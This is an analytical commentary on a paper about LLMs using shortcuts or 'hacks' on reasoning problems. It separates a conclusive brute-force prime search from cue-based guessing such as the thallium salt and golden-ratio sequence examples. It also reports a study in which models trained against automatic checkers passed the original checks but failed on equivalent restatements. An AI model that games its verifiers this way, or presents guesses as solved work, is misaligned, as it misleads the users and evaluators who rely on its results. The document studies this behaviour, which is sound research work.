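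Ren and colleagues object that the search replaces the intended derivation and verifies only that the candidate has the right product. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so if the six numbers are prime and their product is N, no other answer is possible and the check is conclusive. The example therefore seems to fail the third of the paper's own tests. Elsewhere, Ren and colleagues allow trying out candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

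The search is also not a shortcut in the sense used here, because it doesn't rely on a spurious feature whose link to the answer can break. It would work for any other product of six consecutive primes. Even for primes with 100 digits, the average gap between neighbors is only about 230, so six in a row would usually lie within a range of one or two thousand, which a computer could test quickly. But because the search works, a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill in number theory. That is a flaw in the problem as a test, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the factors.

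Other examples in the paper are closer to real shortcuts. A model asked to identify a thallium salt recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass. It did not rule out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), because it never calculated their percentages. Another model, given the numbers 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, recognized a familiar kind of sequence and guessed a formula involving the golden ratio. The familiar beginning is a cue that often accompanies the right formula but does not establish it, since other sequences can start with the same six numbers.

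The search for primes and the guessed formula would both count as hacks under Ren and colleagues' definition. The search remains reliable when the problem changes, provided it checks its answer conclusively. The formula relies on the problem's resemblance to earlier ones, so it may fail when that resemblance ends. The 37.4% figure includes both kinds of hack, so it doesn't measure how often models would fail on altered problems.

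Ren and colleagues suspect that rewarding only a correct final answer during training encourages guessing, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof, but they did not test this. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic tasks to study models trained with automatic checkers. Some answers passed the check on the original task but failed on an equivalent restatement, which a genuine solution would also have passed. In a controlled experiment, a gap between results on the two versions appeared when the team trained a model with a checker that used only the original task, and stayed near zero when the checker used the restated one.
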